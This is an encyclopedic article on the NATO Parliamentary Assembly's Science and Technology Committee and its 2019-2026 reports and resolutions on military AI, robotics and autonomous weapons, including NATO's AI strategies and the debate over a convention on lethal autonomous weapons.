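# The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's Science and Technology Committee on military AI, 2019 to 2026

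## How the committee works and what its reports can do

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, founded in 1955, brings together legislators from NATO's 32 member countries. It is institutionally separate from NATO and can advise Allied governments but has no power over them. Since 2019 its Science and Technology Committee has adopted a series of reports on artificial intelligence, robotics and drones in war, and has submitted resolutions on the same subjects to the full Assembly.

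The NATO Parliamentary Assembly had 281 members in 2024, according to its *Annual Presidential Report 2024* (2024). Each national parliament chooses its own delegation. The Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) require each delegation to reflect the political balance at home and bar members of a government from serving. Delegates speak and act on their own responsibility, and their statements do not bind their governments or parliaments.

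A lethal autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though definitions are disputed. An uncrewed system is a vehicle or vessel with nobody aboard. It may be autonomous or steered remotely by a person, so an uncrewed drone is not necessarily a lethal autonomous weapons system. Interoperability is the ability of different Allies' forces and equipment to work together.

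### The committee and its sub-committee

The Assembly has five committees: Democracy and Security, Defence and Security, Economics and Security, Political, and Science and Technology. In the Assembly's rules of 2021 the Science and Technology Committee has 40 fixed seats, which makes it the joint smallest. The United States holds seven, while France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom hold three each. Canada, Poland and Spain have two, and twelve other countries have one. Nine small delegations may also attend, but they can vote in only three or four of the five committees and have to choose which. (Finland and Sweden joined NATO after that edition of the rules.)

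Even so, small delegations have done much of the writing. Each report has a rapporteur, the legislator who drafts it and presents it for adoption. Three of the committee's four main reports on AI, robotics and uncrewed systems since 2019 had rapporteurs from Slovenia or Luxembourg, which each have three seats in the Assembly.

The Sub-Committee on Technology Trends and Security, whose documents carry the code STCTTS, sits under the full committee. The full committee elects the sub-committee's chair, up to three vice-chairs and a rapporteur, for one-year terms that it can renew twice. The sub-committee cannot adopt reports on its own, so its 2019 report on AI, for instance, went to the full committee for a vote.

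### From draft to adopted text

A report takes most of a year. The Standing Committee, a steering body with one voting member per country, approves the subjects. The rapporteur writes a preliminary draft, and the Assembly's secretariat sends it to delegations at least four weeks before the meeting. Members discuss it at the spring session. Under the Assembly's rules, the rapporteur must take account of their remarks, but "in whatever form they deem appropriate", so the spring debate is advisory.

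The committee votes on a report at the annual session in the autumn. Three delegates from three different countries, or the head of a delegation, can propose an amendment. The committee votes on the amendments and then adopts the report, rejects it or merely takes note of it. A simple majority of the votes cast is enough, and abstentions do not count. The Assembly publishes only reports that a committee has adopted.

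Reports do not go on to the whole Assembly for endorsement. The rules list the kinds of text on which the Assembly takes a position, and reports are not on the list. The Parliament of Australia's *Report of the Parliamentary Delegation to Canada* (2025), on the 2024 annual session in Montréal, describes the process differently, with both reports and policy recommendations going to the whole Assembly for endorsement.

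A resolution must pass two votes, one in the committee and then one in the plenary. The general rapporteur or a special rapporteur presents the draft at both stages. In the plenary, an amendment needs the support of five delegates from three countries or of the head of a delegation. The plenary vote can be scheduled for the day after the committee debate, as it was in Lisbon in 2021, according to the website of Nusrat Ghani, a British delegate.

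Once adopted, a resolution is the formal view of the Assembly as a whole, and it can address governments, parliaments or international organisations. That gives it more political standing than a report and no more legal force. The other kinds of text differ mainly in where they come from and where they go:

- A recommendation asks the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body of member-state representatives, to take some action, and the Assembly expects a reply.
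- A declaration goes straight to the plenary at the president's request, with the Standing Committee's approval, and so bypasses the five committees.
- An opinion answers a formal request from the Council or from an international organisation.

The Assembly also calls its resolutions "policy recommendations". A resolution does not necessarily cover everything the committee adopted that year. In 2019, the committee's Resolution 459 dealt with cyber defence, the subject of its general report, but not with AI, the subject of the sub-committee's report.

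The 2022 general report on resilience, for example, changed rapporteurs during drafting. In the preliminary draft of 9 May, *Strengthening Alliance S&T Resilience*, Ghani (2022) asked how Allies could protect their research and innovation from outside pressure. Ghani's main worries were Chinese espionage, dependence on China, which provided over 85% of the world's rare-earth supply, and Chinese and Russian challenges to shared norms and technical standards. AI was a minor theme. Ghani cited an index that ranked China second in the world in AI and Russia thirty-second, and noted that Russia was considering partly autonomous drones for its war in Ukraine. Ghani ended by calling for more investment in critical technologies, faster digitisation at NATO and a stronger common understanding of ethical standards.

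According to its cover note, the document represented only the rapporteur's views until the committee adopted it, and its sources were public material and unclassified Assembly meetings. A report based on such sources can put pressure on governments, but it is unlikely to tell a specialist anything new about what those governments' armed forces have.

The adopted report appears under another name. A document list published with the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's press release *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation* (2020) credits the 2022 general report of the same title to Sven Clement of Luxembourg. The opening is a reworked version of Ghani's, down to the phrase "upholding a competitive pace in Research and Development", so Clement seems to have taken over the draft. An adopted report may therefore contain work by someone other than the rapporteur it names.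 No public explanation for the handover has been found. Under the rules, the chair appoints an acting rapporteur when the elected one leaves parliament or otherwise cannot continue. Clement was probably appointed this way, since he also wrote the committee's special report on climate change that year and a delegate may hold only one office at a time.

### Officers and rapporteurs

The committee elects a chair, up to three vice-chairs and a general rapporteur at each annual session, and it may add special rapporteurs. Nobody who has held an office for three consecutive years can be re-elected to it. The table below is based on the same NATO Parliamentary Assembly document list and, for Kevan Jones as chair, on the Assembly's *Parliamentarians emphasise importance of NATO's Science and Technology network for COVID-19 response* (2020). It shows only the dates for which there is evidence, so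 actual terms may have been longer.

| Role | Name | Country | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | Maria Martens | Netherlands | October 2018 |
| Committee chair | Kevan Jones | United Kingdom | July 2020 |
| Committee chair | No name found | – | 2021–2026 |
| Sub-committee chair | Jarno Limnéll (probable) | Finland | Undated |
| General report | Susan Davis | United States | 2019, 2020 |
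| General report | Nusrat Ghani (draft) | United Kingdom | May 2022 |
| General report | Sven Clement (adopted text) | Luxembourg | 2022 |
| General report | Njall Trausti Fridbertsson | Iceland | 2023–2025 |
| Special report | Leona Alleslev | Canada | 2019, 2020 |
| Special report | Kevan Jones | United Kingdom | 2020 |
| Special report | Sven Clement | Luxembourg | 2022–2024 |
| Sub-committee or other report | Leona Alleslev | Canada | 2018 |
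| Sub-committee or other report | Matej Tonin | Slovenia | 2018, 2019 |
| Sub-committee or other report | Philippe Michel-Kleisbauer | France | 2020 (draft) |
| Sub-committee or other report | Sven Clement | Luxembourg | 2021; 2025 (acting) |
| Sub-committee or other report | Njall Trausti Fridbertsson | Iceland | 2022 |
| Sub-committee or other report | Joe Weingarten | Germany | 2023, 2024 |

No source found names Jones's successor or the committee's current chair. Jones held the post by July 2020, so the three-year limit should have forced a change by 2023 at the latest. The committee was due to elect officers at the 2026 annual session, which the calendar on the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *70th Annual Session* page places in Berlin on 20–23 November, but no published result has been found. The Assembly's website lists Brynja Huld Oskarsdottir, an Assembly official and not an elected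 member, as the committee's director.

The evidence for Limnéll as chair comes from an undated NATO Parliamentary Assembly news item about a visit to Estonia and Finland by two sub-committees, one on resilience and civil security and the other on technology trends. It lists Oğuz Üçüncü of Türkiye and Limnéll as the delegation's chairs, in the same order as the sub-committees, which suggests that Limnéll chairs the one on technology trends. But a vice-chair or the rapporteur can lead a visit when the chair is away, so the item does not confirm this.

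### How the Assembly reaches governments

None of these texts is binding, so their effect depends on whether governments act on them. The Standing Committee is responsible for pressing for implementation through the North Atlantic Council, and NATO's secretary general replies in writing. The rules mention an expected reply only for recommendations, but in practice the replies also cover resolutions.

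NATO (2020) replied to the 2019 resolutions four months after the Assembly adopted them, and the replies give a fair idea of the response a committee receives. The secretary general welcomed Resolution 459 on cyber defence and then mostly described work already under way. Allies had stated in 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger collective defence, declared cyberspace a domain of operations in 2016, agreed in 2018 to set up a Cyberspace Operations Centre, and agreed a guide to possible responses in February 2019. These steps all came before the resolution, so it cannot have caused them. No published NATO reply has been found to Resolution 495, the committee's 2024 text on military AI, or to Resolution 503, its 2025 text on uncrewed warfare.

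The ambassadors on the North Atlantic Council also meet the Standing Committee in person each February. The Assembly's president and NATO's secretary general jointly chair the meeting, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2025), and NATO (2024) recorded the same format for the previous year. The Science and Technology Committee's chair is automatically a member of the Standing Committee, so the committee has a member at these meetings. The Assembly's president also addresses NATO summits.

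The committee's remaining route to influence is through national parliaments, where delegates can vote on defence budgets and question ministers. Delegates may have the most power there, but their influence is also hardest to trace. Dutch parliamentary papers, for example, include the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025* (2025), so Dutch legislators can read the resolutions, but it is unclear whether any of them acted on one. No budget vote or national law is known to have been traced to a text from the committee.

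The existing claims of influence come from the Assembly itself. Its policy brief *2022 NATO Strategic Concept & Assembly Recommendations* (2022) compares 21 Assembly proposals with the strategy that NATO leaders adopted in Madrid in June 2022, and finds a good deal of overlap, including on investment in new technology. A later brief by the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2024) calls the decisions of the 2024 Washington summit "generally in line with Assembly recommendations".

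Overlap between the Assembly's requests and NATO policy is weak evidence of influence, because the Assembly often asks for things that governments already want. The 2022 brief lists the strategy's commitment to responsible use of new technologies as something the Assembly had urged, in a contribution that its Standing Committee approved in February 2022. But NATO had already adopted its six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence the year before. No known independent study or statement by a NATO or national official credits any of the committee's texts with changing policy.

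A better test is a proposal that the Assembly has championed largely on its own, and its record there is poor. In 2019 Resolution 454, from a different committee, asked Allies to consider a structure inside NATO to monitor and support democratic standards among members. The secretary general answered that bodies such as the United Nations and the Council of Europe were well placed to do the monitoring. The Assembly kept pushing, and its proposal became a Centre for Democratic Resilience at NATO headquarters. In 2022 it reported near-unanimous support among Allied governments, but NATO decides by consensus. By the end of 2024 the Assembly counted 18 resolutions in favour of the centre and was still asking for it.

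## 2019 to 2023: the first AI report and the turn to robotics

The committee took up AI because it was already worried that NATO was losing its technological lead. In October 2017 Thomas Marino, a US delegate, warned that "NATO's technological edge is eroding" and that Allied forces often struggled to keep up with the pace of innovation, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Military tech edge at risk, NATO member governments warned* (2017). A year later Leona Alleslev of Canada devoted a report to the same concern.

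According to the German Bundestag's summary of the November 2018 session in Halifax, Alleslev warned that NATO reacted too slowly to new research and might not be ready for future wars. She wanted scientists to work much more closely with the people who plan and buy equipment. She also pointed out how hard it had become for armed forces to compete with rich technology companies for engineers.

Roland Hartwig, a German delegate, noted that the United States and the United Kingdom were far ahead of the other Allies and that it was unclear how the alliance as a whole would benefit. That April, the Congressional Research Service's *Transatlantic Perspectives on Defense Innovation* (2018), written for the US Congress, had warned that if the United States built its strategy around new technology and its Allies did not keep pace, US and Allied forces might find it harder to fight together. Alleslev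 and the invited experts recommended joint research and much faster procurement. The plenary then adopted a matching text, Resolution 453, which appears in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Resolutions* (2018).

By the end of 2018 the committee was concerned about two gaps, one between NATO and its rivals and one among the Allies, and its first AI report dealt with both.

### Matej Tonin's report on AI, 2019

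Matej Tonin of Slovenia had already written sub-committee reports on the internet of things and on terrorists' use of encrypted messaging. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Tonin, 2019), he examined two military uses of AI. The first was information and decision support, or software that helps commanders make sense of data and choose what to do. The second was robotic systems that can act with some autonomy. He expected AI to affect every level and area of warfare.

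The report covers both technical and non-technical obstacles. Tonin presented three of them to the committee in Bratislava in June 2019, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Frühjahrstagung der deutschen Delegation in der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2020). Developing new applications would take more money, and innovation had to speed up so that AI came into commercial use sooner. AI specialists were also hard to recruit and keep, a problem Alleslev had raised too.

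Tonin treated the legal and ethical questions in the draft as more important still. Tonin told the committee that lethal autonomous weapons systems did not yet exist. States agreed that humans must keep control of them, Tonin said, but were still negotiating what control meant and how to write it into law. Sven Koopmans of the Netherlands objected that both states and non-state groups already had such weapons, and asked whether the world needed new rules, a treaty or a ban. Tonin doubted that the weapons existed but agreed that human control was indispensable.

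Which delegate was right depends mostly on the definition. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. It qualifies under a broad definition that covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action, but not under one limited to machines that hunt people or vehicles across a battlefield. In the German record, neither delegate names a particular weapon, so they may have been talking about different things.

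The committee returned to the question in London on 13 October 2019. The Deutscher Bundestag's *65. Jahrestagung der deutschen Delegation in der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2020) suggests that Tonin had become more pessimistic about regulation. Fabrizio Ortis of Italy asked whether laws should come before the technology. Tonin answered that development was going ahead anyway, that no higher authority could decide the matter, and that the world was far from agreeing on rules. He thought human control over the use of AI and autonomous weapons was probably the only point on which every country could agree. Jean-Christophe Lagarde of France wondered whether it made sense to discuss ethical rules if China, Russia and private individuals would ignore them.

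Even that one point of agreement was weaker than it sounded. States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations for several years, under a treaty on conventional weapons. *Convergence* (2019), a review of the talks by the peace organisation PAX, quotes a guiding principle from 2018 under which human responsibility must remain, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". But a commander can be responsible for a weapon without controlling which targets it picks, so a government could accept the principle and still buy the weapon.

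The report also surveyed military AI programmes in Europe and North America. In the London debate, Tonin cited a French plan for an ethics committee on AI in defence as an example of how Allies were handling the ethics. Tonin also wanted governments to explain to citizens why AI mattered. The committee adopted the report unanimously and, at the same meeting, elected Tonin chair of the sub-committee and Kevan Jones chair of the full committee.

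Tonin drew two main conclusions:

- The Allies that lead in defence innovation must keep their lead by investing in research and development on military AI.
- The gap in defence AI between Allies must stay small enough for interoperability to bridge it.

The first was a response to China, whose military AI programme Tonin called worrying. The second is about how much difference in technology an alliance can tolerate. Two armies with unequal technology can still fight together if their systems exchange data in a common format. That stops working when the gap is too wide, for example if one army's software picks out targets in seconds and the other's staff need hours to check them.

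The two conclusions also conflict, because the gap grows if only the leading Allies spend more. Tonin needed the other Allies to invest as well, but Bryan Wells, NATO's chief scientist, said at the same meeting that how much each country put into AI and big data depended heavily on what it expected to get out of them. A country with a small army and low expectations would presumably spend little.

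### Defence innovation and arms control, 2020 and 2021

Alleslev's 2020 special report shifted the focus from inventing technology to adopting it. She told an online meeting that September that NATO countries were still second to none in many fields of research, so they were in a "technology adoption race" more than a technology race. According to the Assembly, she blamed past cuts in military research funding and the spread of commercial technology, which gave even non-state groups useful military capabilities. She proposed seed money for demonstrations and quick studies, more tolerance of risk, and tighter limits on work with military-linked institutions in China and Russia.

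Alleslev's argument fits AI well, although she did not single out AI in that presentation. Private companies develop most AI, and the hard part for an army is to buy it, test it and train people to use it.

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's Resolution 472, *Reviving Arms Control in a Dynamic Strategic Environment* (October 2021), has less to do with AI. It opens with growing competition between states and rapid technological change, then turns to nuclear treaties. Nusrat Ghani's draft urged Allies to consult each other on arms control through NATO, spend more on research and development, and get better at detecting biological weapons, according to a press release on her website. Since it combined arms control with higher research spending, it was hardly a call to slow technological development.

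The committee did discuss AI at length at the same Lisbon session, apart from the resolution. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, warned that people could not always predict how autonomous systems that learn would behave in new circumstances. He was less concerned that machines would soon learn common sense, planning or high-level reasoning. AI has since advanced a great deal in planning and reasoning, and unpredictable behaviour is still a concern. David van Weel, the NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, repeated Alleslev's point about adoption and said governments had let a gap open between themselves and the companies and universities that build the technology.

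### NATO's AI strategy and the gap between Allies

NATO adopted its first AI strategy later that month. A year or so earlier, Hill (2020) wrote in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that talks within NATO were still at an early stage and that NATO had no agreed policy on military AI, although several countries had their own strategies.

The strategy has four aims, as published by NATO: to encourage responsible development and use of AI, to speed up its adoption while improving interoperability, to protect Allied AI and the ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use by others. Its best-known part is the six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover every type of military AI over its whole life:

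- **Lawfulness.** Allies develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law where they apply.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** People exercise appropriate judgment and care, and there is clear human responsibility for the outcome.
- **Explainability and traceability.** The relevant people can understand an application well enough and can review its methods and sources. NATO or national bodies verify it.
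- **Reliability.** Each application has an explicit, well-defined use. Allies test its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life.
- **Governability.** An application does what its developers intended and allows appropriate interaction with people. Users can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation.** Allies take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and in data.

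The principles are a political commitment and do not create or change legal obligations. NATO describes them as a baseline because some Allies already had national principles.

Much of this matches what Tonin had asked for two years before. The strategy aims for faster adoption, though the published text sets no spending target and Tonin had wanted more investment. It also calls for a capable workforce, which fits Tonin's worry about a shortage of specialists. Interoperability is central to both. The principles also cover topics absent from the records of Tonin's two debates, such as bias in data.

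The main difference concerns autonomous weapons, which were the most disputed subject in Tonin's debates but are not mentioned in the published strategy. The strategy refers to human responsibility and "appropriate human-machine interaction", but does not use the phrase "human control". Each Ally can decide what is appropriate. Allies that wanted a ban could therefore sign the strategy alongside Allies that were developing autonomous weapons.

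The similarities, like other overlaps between the Assembly's requests and NATO policy, are weak evidence that the Assembly influenced NATO. NATO attributes the principles to approaches Allies had already taken and to work in international forums.

The harder test of Tonin's report is whether the gap between Allies has stayed small enough to bridge, and even in 2026 the public evidence does not settle this. The signs of uneven progress are mostly old and indirect. They include Hartwig's remark from 2018 and the two AI strategies Hill cited, one from the French armed forces ministry and a national one from the German government, at a time when NATO as a whole had none. NATO's later, revised strategy still lists "growing interoperability between all AI systems" among the results NATO hopes for. That suggests the work is unfinished, but NATO would presumably want more interoperability however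 well things were going.

There seems to be no public comparison of the AI that each Ally's forces actually use. Budgets and strategy papers could not replace one, because two armies can spend similar sums on systems that cannot work together. Tonin's conclusion is sensible advice, but it is almost impossible to prove wrong because it has no threshold for when a gap is too large.

### From future warfare to robots, 2022 and 2023

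The committee's report *Technological Innovation for Future Warfare* (Fridbertsson, 2022) offered some first observations on the war in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion that February, and warned that armies tend to prepare for the last war. Njall Trausti Fridbertsson, an Icelandic delegate, concentrated on emerging and disruptive technologies, NATO's term for a group that includes AI, quantum technology and autonomy. The Assembly's summary of the report does not discuss AI separately. In an earlier draft, which the website I-AML quoted, Fridbertsson wanted Allies to develop new concepts of warfare while "strengthening interoperability at the same time". This repeated Tonin's second concern but applied it to military technology in general.

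The committee's next text to cover autonomy in any depth was *Developing Future Capabilities*, a short report on robots that Joe Weingarten of Germany wrote for the sub-committee. The full committee adopted it in Copenhagen on 7 October 2023. Weingarten (2023) expected robots and autonomous systems to be crucial to future forces, although armies were still having trouble fitting them into existing units. The report leaves out cyber and information warfare, where Weingarten also expected AI to matter.

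Weingarten argued that uncrewed systems could militarise places that people can barely reach, above all the deep sea and the seabed. Only autonomous systems, in this view, could fight there or monitor cables and other infrastructure. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so without a cable, an operator cannot steer an underwater vehicle remotely the way a pilot steers an aerial drone.

In 2019, the committee adopted a report by Alleslev on anti-submarine warfare. Fridbertsson presented it on her behalf and argued for combining crewed and uncrewed vessels once navies had solved problems such as secure communication and refuelling. According to the German Bundestag's record, James Henry Bergeron, a political adviser at NATO's maritime command, estimated at the same meeting that uncrewed underwater systems were about ten years from use.

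Days after the committee adopted Weingarten's report, Finland and then Sweden reported damage to undersea infrastructure, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Bolstering NATO's Technological Edge & Economic Resilience*. NATO leaders had already endorsed a plan at their Vilnius summit that July to monitor the oceans with satellites, sensors, AI and uncrewed vehicles, as Moutso (2025) describes in *Disruptive Underwater Unmanned Vehicles (UUVs) in the Future Fleet*. In June 2025, researchers from CMRE, NATO's maritime research centre, deployed a network of uncrewed systems to support NATO's increased monitoring of the Baltic. Weingarten was right about the technology's direction, though it is unclear how autonomous that network was.

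Weingarten considered swarms one of the greatest challenges of the future battlefield and thought the effects of AI-controlled swarms were unknown. A swarm here means a large group of drones that coordinate their movements and targets, so the group can adapt when a defender shoots some of them down.

Attacks on ships in the Red Sea soon afterwards showed the difference. The US destroyer Carney dealt with 14 drones in one attack, which the US military called a "drone wave". According to European Security & Defence's *Swarm Chasers* (2024), the drones arrived together but with no evident system coordinating them. Large attacks of this kind are already a serious problem for defenders, who may run short of missiles, but they are not evidence that the swarms Weingarten feared had arrived.

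Weingarten wrote that the impact of uncrewed systems in Ukraine "shows the importance of autonomous systems, especially drone warfare". This conflates uncrewed systems with autonomous ones, since the success of drones flown by human pilots does not by itself prove the value of autonomy.

A better argument for a connection came up elsewhere at the same Copenhagen session. Maksym Suprun, a Ukrainian brigade commander, described Russia's superior electronic warfare, according to the Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to automate, because a drone that can finish its mission alone is much less vulnerable to jamming.

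The report discusses Chinese and Russian work on military robots and ends with the risks of greater autonomy. Weingarten concluded that NATO had to keep its technological edge. Two experts from the Royal Danish Defence College who addressed the committee that day were more cautious. Andreas Graae argued that drones would not make conventional weapons obsolete, that their operators still faced physical danger and psychological trauma, and that soldiers would have to learn how far to trust the machines. Iben Yde, a specialist in military law, doubted that outside powers would respect blanket bans and preferred national rules that varied with the risk of each system. Lagarde had raised a similar doubt in 2019, and the committee would face it again in 2024 with the call for a convention on autonomous weapons.

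The committee's Copenhagen resolution was about protecting maritime infrastructure, the subject of Fridbertsson's general report. As with AI in 2019, the committee produced a report on robotics but no separate resolution.

Weingarten judged that there were "very few, if any" fully autonomous systems in 2023, but that technical progress would make them possible. Tonin had been slightly more categorical in spring 2019, telling the committee that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist. The two statements are not directly comparable, though, because Weingarten was counting all robots, not only weapons.

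The prediction of more autonomy looks sound in 2026. In January NATO's research organisation published a study of how to balance human decision-making with increasingly autonomous systems, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. It is less clear whether "very few, if any" is still true. Armed forces rarely disclose how much a weapon does without its operator, and the same machine may attack on its own in one mode and wait for approval in another. The phrase was already an underestimate in 2023 under a broad definition that would include the Phalanx gun, but it may still hold under a strict one that requires a system to choose and carry out a whole mission without people.

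## 2024: the special report on AI and Resolution 495

Sven Clement of Luxembourg, the committee's special rapporteur, presented its next main report on AI after Tonin's. He brought a draft to Sofia in May 2024 and the final version, with a resolution, to Montréal that November. Since Tonin's report, Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ChatGPT had introduced the public to generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request.

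### Clement's report in Sofia and Montréal

According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's summary, Clement started from the view that AI will quickly change how people live, work and fight wars. In Montréal he described several ways armed forces use AI and then the difficulties, which the Deutscher Bundestag's *70. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2025) lists as procurement, technology, interoperability, and the legal and ethical framework.

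Procurement is also an obstacle. A defence ministry buying a ship can write a specification, inspect the finished ship and accept it. An AI system can change whenever its developer retrains it, so a test may mean little a few months later, and a contract built around one delivery date suits it poorly. Rachel Blaney, a Canadian delegate, raised good practice in procurement when the committee discussed the draft in Sofia, according to the Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association.

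In Sofia, the committee also heard Dobroslav Dimitrov, the chair of a Bulgarian association of technology employers, speak about AI and future battlefields. Cheryl Gallant, another Canadian delegate, asked how well early-warning systems could detect AI. This is hard because a defender usually sees only how a drone or cyber attack behaves and has to guess whether software or a person is directing it.

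The German record shows only a short debate in Montréal on 24 November. Stuart Anderson of the United Kingdom asked how laws and governments could keep up with the technology, and Clement replied that the responsible authorities had to follow the work continuously. When Ales Rezar of Slovenia asked about disinformation campaigns that use AI, Clement recommended stronger institutions and better media literacy. The committee then adopted the report unanimously.

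Neither question was about autonomous weapons, the most disputed subject in 2019. Clement's answer to Anderson was rather thin, since a parliament can follow a technology closely and still legislate too slowly.

Clement's stated goal was a universal standard for the military use of AI. Clement was more hopeful about agreement than Tonin had been in 2019, citing recent steps by NATO, the Allies and outside groups. Those steps were mostly voluntary, though, and a universal standard would also need China and Russia to agree.

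Agnes Vadai of Hungary chaired the committee at both sessions. In Montréal, members elected Vincent Blondel of Belgium as the new chair and Jarno Limnéll of Finland as chair of the sub-committee.

### NATO's revised AI strategy

Between the two sessions, on 10 July 2024, NATO released a revised AI strategy during the Washington summit. It was meant to speed up the safe and responsible use of AI, and was still based on the six Principles of Responsible Use from 2021.

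NATO's revised AI strategy made generative AI a top priority, as Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported. It also named AI-enabled disinformation as a concern for the first time, according to Army Technology's *Nato unveils new AI strategy amid rising security concerns* (2024). The strategy mentioned the risk of gender-based violence in information operations, which could include fake sexual images that discredit a female politician or soldier.

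The most practical change in the revised strategy was about testing. Allies had promised in 2021 to test each application throughout its life, which takes laboratories and trained people. NATO now acknowledged that it needed to know more about the available "skilled testers, public and private AI safety bodies" and certification services. It wanted Allies to have access to specialised laboratories and to sandboxes, closed environments where software can fail without doing harm. NATO would then recommend a baseline of good practice for testing and certifying AI.

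This work seems to have gone slowly. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began developing a certification standard in February 2023 and hoped to finish it that year, but in July 2024 NATO was still planning a baseline. A recommendation would also leave each Ally free to field a system that did not meet it.

### What Resolution 495 asks for

The full Assembly adopted Resolution 495 on 25 November 2024, the day after the committee vote. Its title in the Assembly's collected texts is *Harnessing Opportunities of the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The draft caused little argument in committee, where members accepted three amendments after adjusting the wording and passed it unanimously. By comparison, the economics committee had 15 amendments to its own technology resolution at the same session.

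An Assembly resolution opens with recitals, which set out what the Assembly recognises, welcomes or regrets but do not call for action. Its demands of governments and parliaments follow under the word "urges". Resolution 495 places the need for a convention on autonomous weapons and China's refusal to endorse the Seoul blueprint in the recitals, and its demands are mostly practical.

The Assembly wants Allies to stay ahead of their rivals in military AI, as the committee had wanted since 2018. In Montréal, the committee also discussed what this requires. Njall Trausti Fridbertsson's report on semiconductors, adopted the same day, recommended less dependence on China and more secure military supply chains. AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, so an Ally that lacks them could fall behind even with excellent programmers. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, told the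 committee that Canada had taken precautions to keep publicly funded research out of the wrong hands. Champagne also wanted a common strategy for exports of technology with both civilian and military uses.

Allies can share AI only if their data are compatible. If one army labels images of vehicles by model and another labels them only as "tracked" or "wheeled", a program trained on the first set cannot make full use of the second. A commander who receives reports from both armies may also count the same tank twice. Common standards would help, but governments would still have to decide which data to share, and some of the most useful military data, such as recordings of enemy radar, are among the most secret.

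The Assembly wants every Ally to reach a minimum level of AI adoption. This is the clearest advance on Tonin, who set no threshold for the gap between Allies. A minimum would give the weaker Allies a target, but to keep the gap from growing, it would have to rise as the leading Allies advanced.

The minimum would also be hard to measure without a public comparison of the Allies' military AI. A country could buy a software licence for every headquarters and count that as adoption even if nobody used the software. A better measure might be whether a unit can perform a specific task with units from other Allies, such as passing a target from one country's sensor to another country's artillery within a set time.

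Ethical oversight and public trust depend on each other, since citizens have little reason to trust a system that nobody outside the armed forces can examine. Some national parliaments can see classified papers, so the Assembly's members are among the people best placed to provide this oversight, although they would need technical help to judge whether a test of an AI system was sound.

**Alignment with the European Union.** Twenty-three of NATO's 32 members are in the EU, and two sets of standards would mean extra work for them. However, the EU has no general law on military AI for NATO to match. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Alignment would therefore mainly concern technical standards, research money and joint purchases. The many companies that sell to both civilian and military buyers would gain most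 from compatible rules.

The Assembly wants people to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was hardly controversial among the Allies. The three that have nuclear weapons, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, had made a similar commitment in 2022. On 16 November 2024, nine days before the Assembly voted, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China agreed on the same point.

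What counts as control is less clear. A president may personally decide to launch, but with only minutes to decide and based on a warning from software. If the software mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, the president's decision may not help much. A rule that covers only the final order is therefore weaker than one that also covers the information behind it.

### The call for a convention

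In the resolution's third recital, the Assembly reaffirms the need for an international convention on AI in lethal autonomous weapons systems. "Reaffirms" implies that the Assembly had called for one before, but no earlier Assembly text doing so has been found.

Resolution 472, the committee's arms control text of 2021, comes closest to calling for a treaty but falls some way short. In it, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly urged Allies to explore "preliminary rules-of-the-road, standards, and norms" for the military use of emerging and disruptive technologies, including AI and autonomy. The resolution also described those technologies as potentially useful for verifying arms control agreements. In Tonin's debates in 2019, a treaty came up only as a question.

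The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a different body with a similar name, took up the subject in January 2023. Its *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2023) considers the weapons under European human rights law. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly cannot reaffirm another assembly's position as its own. "Reaffirming" may be loose drafting, since the word is common in resolutions of this kind.

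The recital is also not backed by any demand that governments negotiate, support or sign a convention. The German record shows a unanimous vote, even though the US government opposes a new treaty and at least one US delegate, Rich McCormick, took part in the committee's meeting that day. Delegates do not speak for their governments, but the lack of a demand may also have made the text much easier to accept.

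The recital goes further than NATO's position. In October 2022, NATO published a summary of its autonomy plan, which is meant to help Allies adopt autonomous systems responsibly. The plan relies on the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for years. The two positions would be compatible if the Assembly had in mind a new protocol to that treaty. States have added protocols before, including a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. A separate treaty, negotiated elsewhere, would depart more clearly from NATO's approach.

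Another weakness of the recital's wording is that a convention on AI in autonomous weapons might not cover those that work without AI, such as early versions of the Phalanx gun. If the aim is to keep people in control of attacks, the type of software should not matter much.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not fill the gap either, because it excludes defence, as the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe points out. States are still bound by humanitarian and human rights law.

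### Allied governments and the UN talks

The United States and the United Kingdom are the leading Allied opponents of a new treaty. Both argue that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. That law requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whether a person or a machine picks the target. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, including a political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. Opponents also worry that a broad treaty could outlaw useful defensive weapons, or that rivals would sign it and cheat. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether a drone could attack without its operator, especially if a software update could quickly add that ability, whereas they can verify limits on missiles by counting them.

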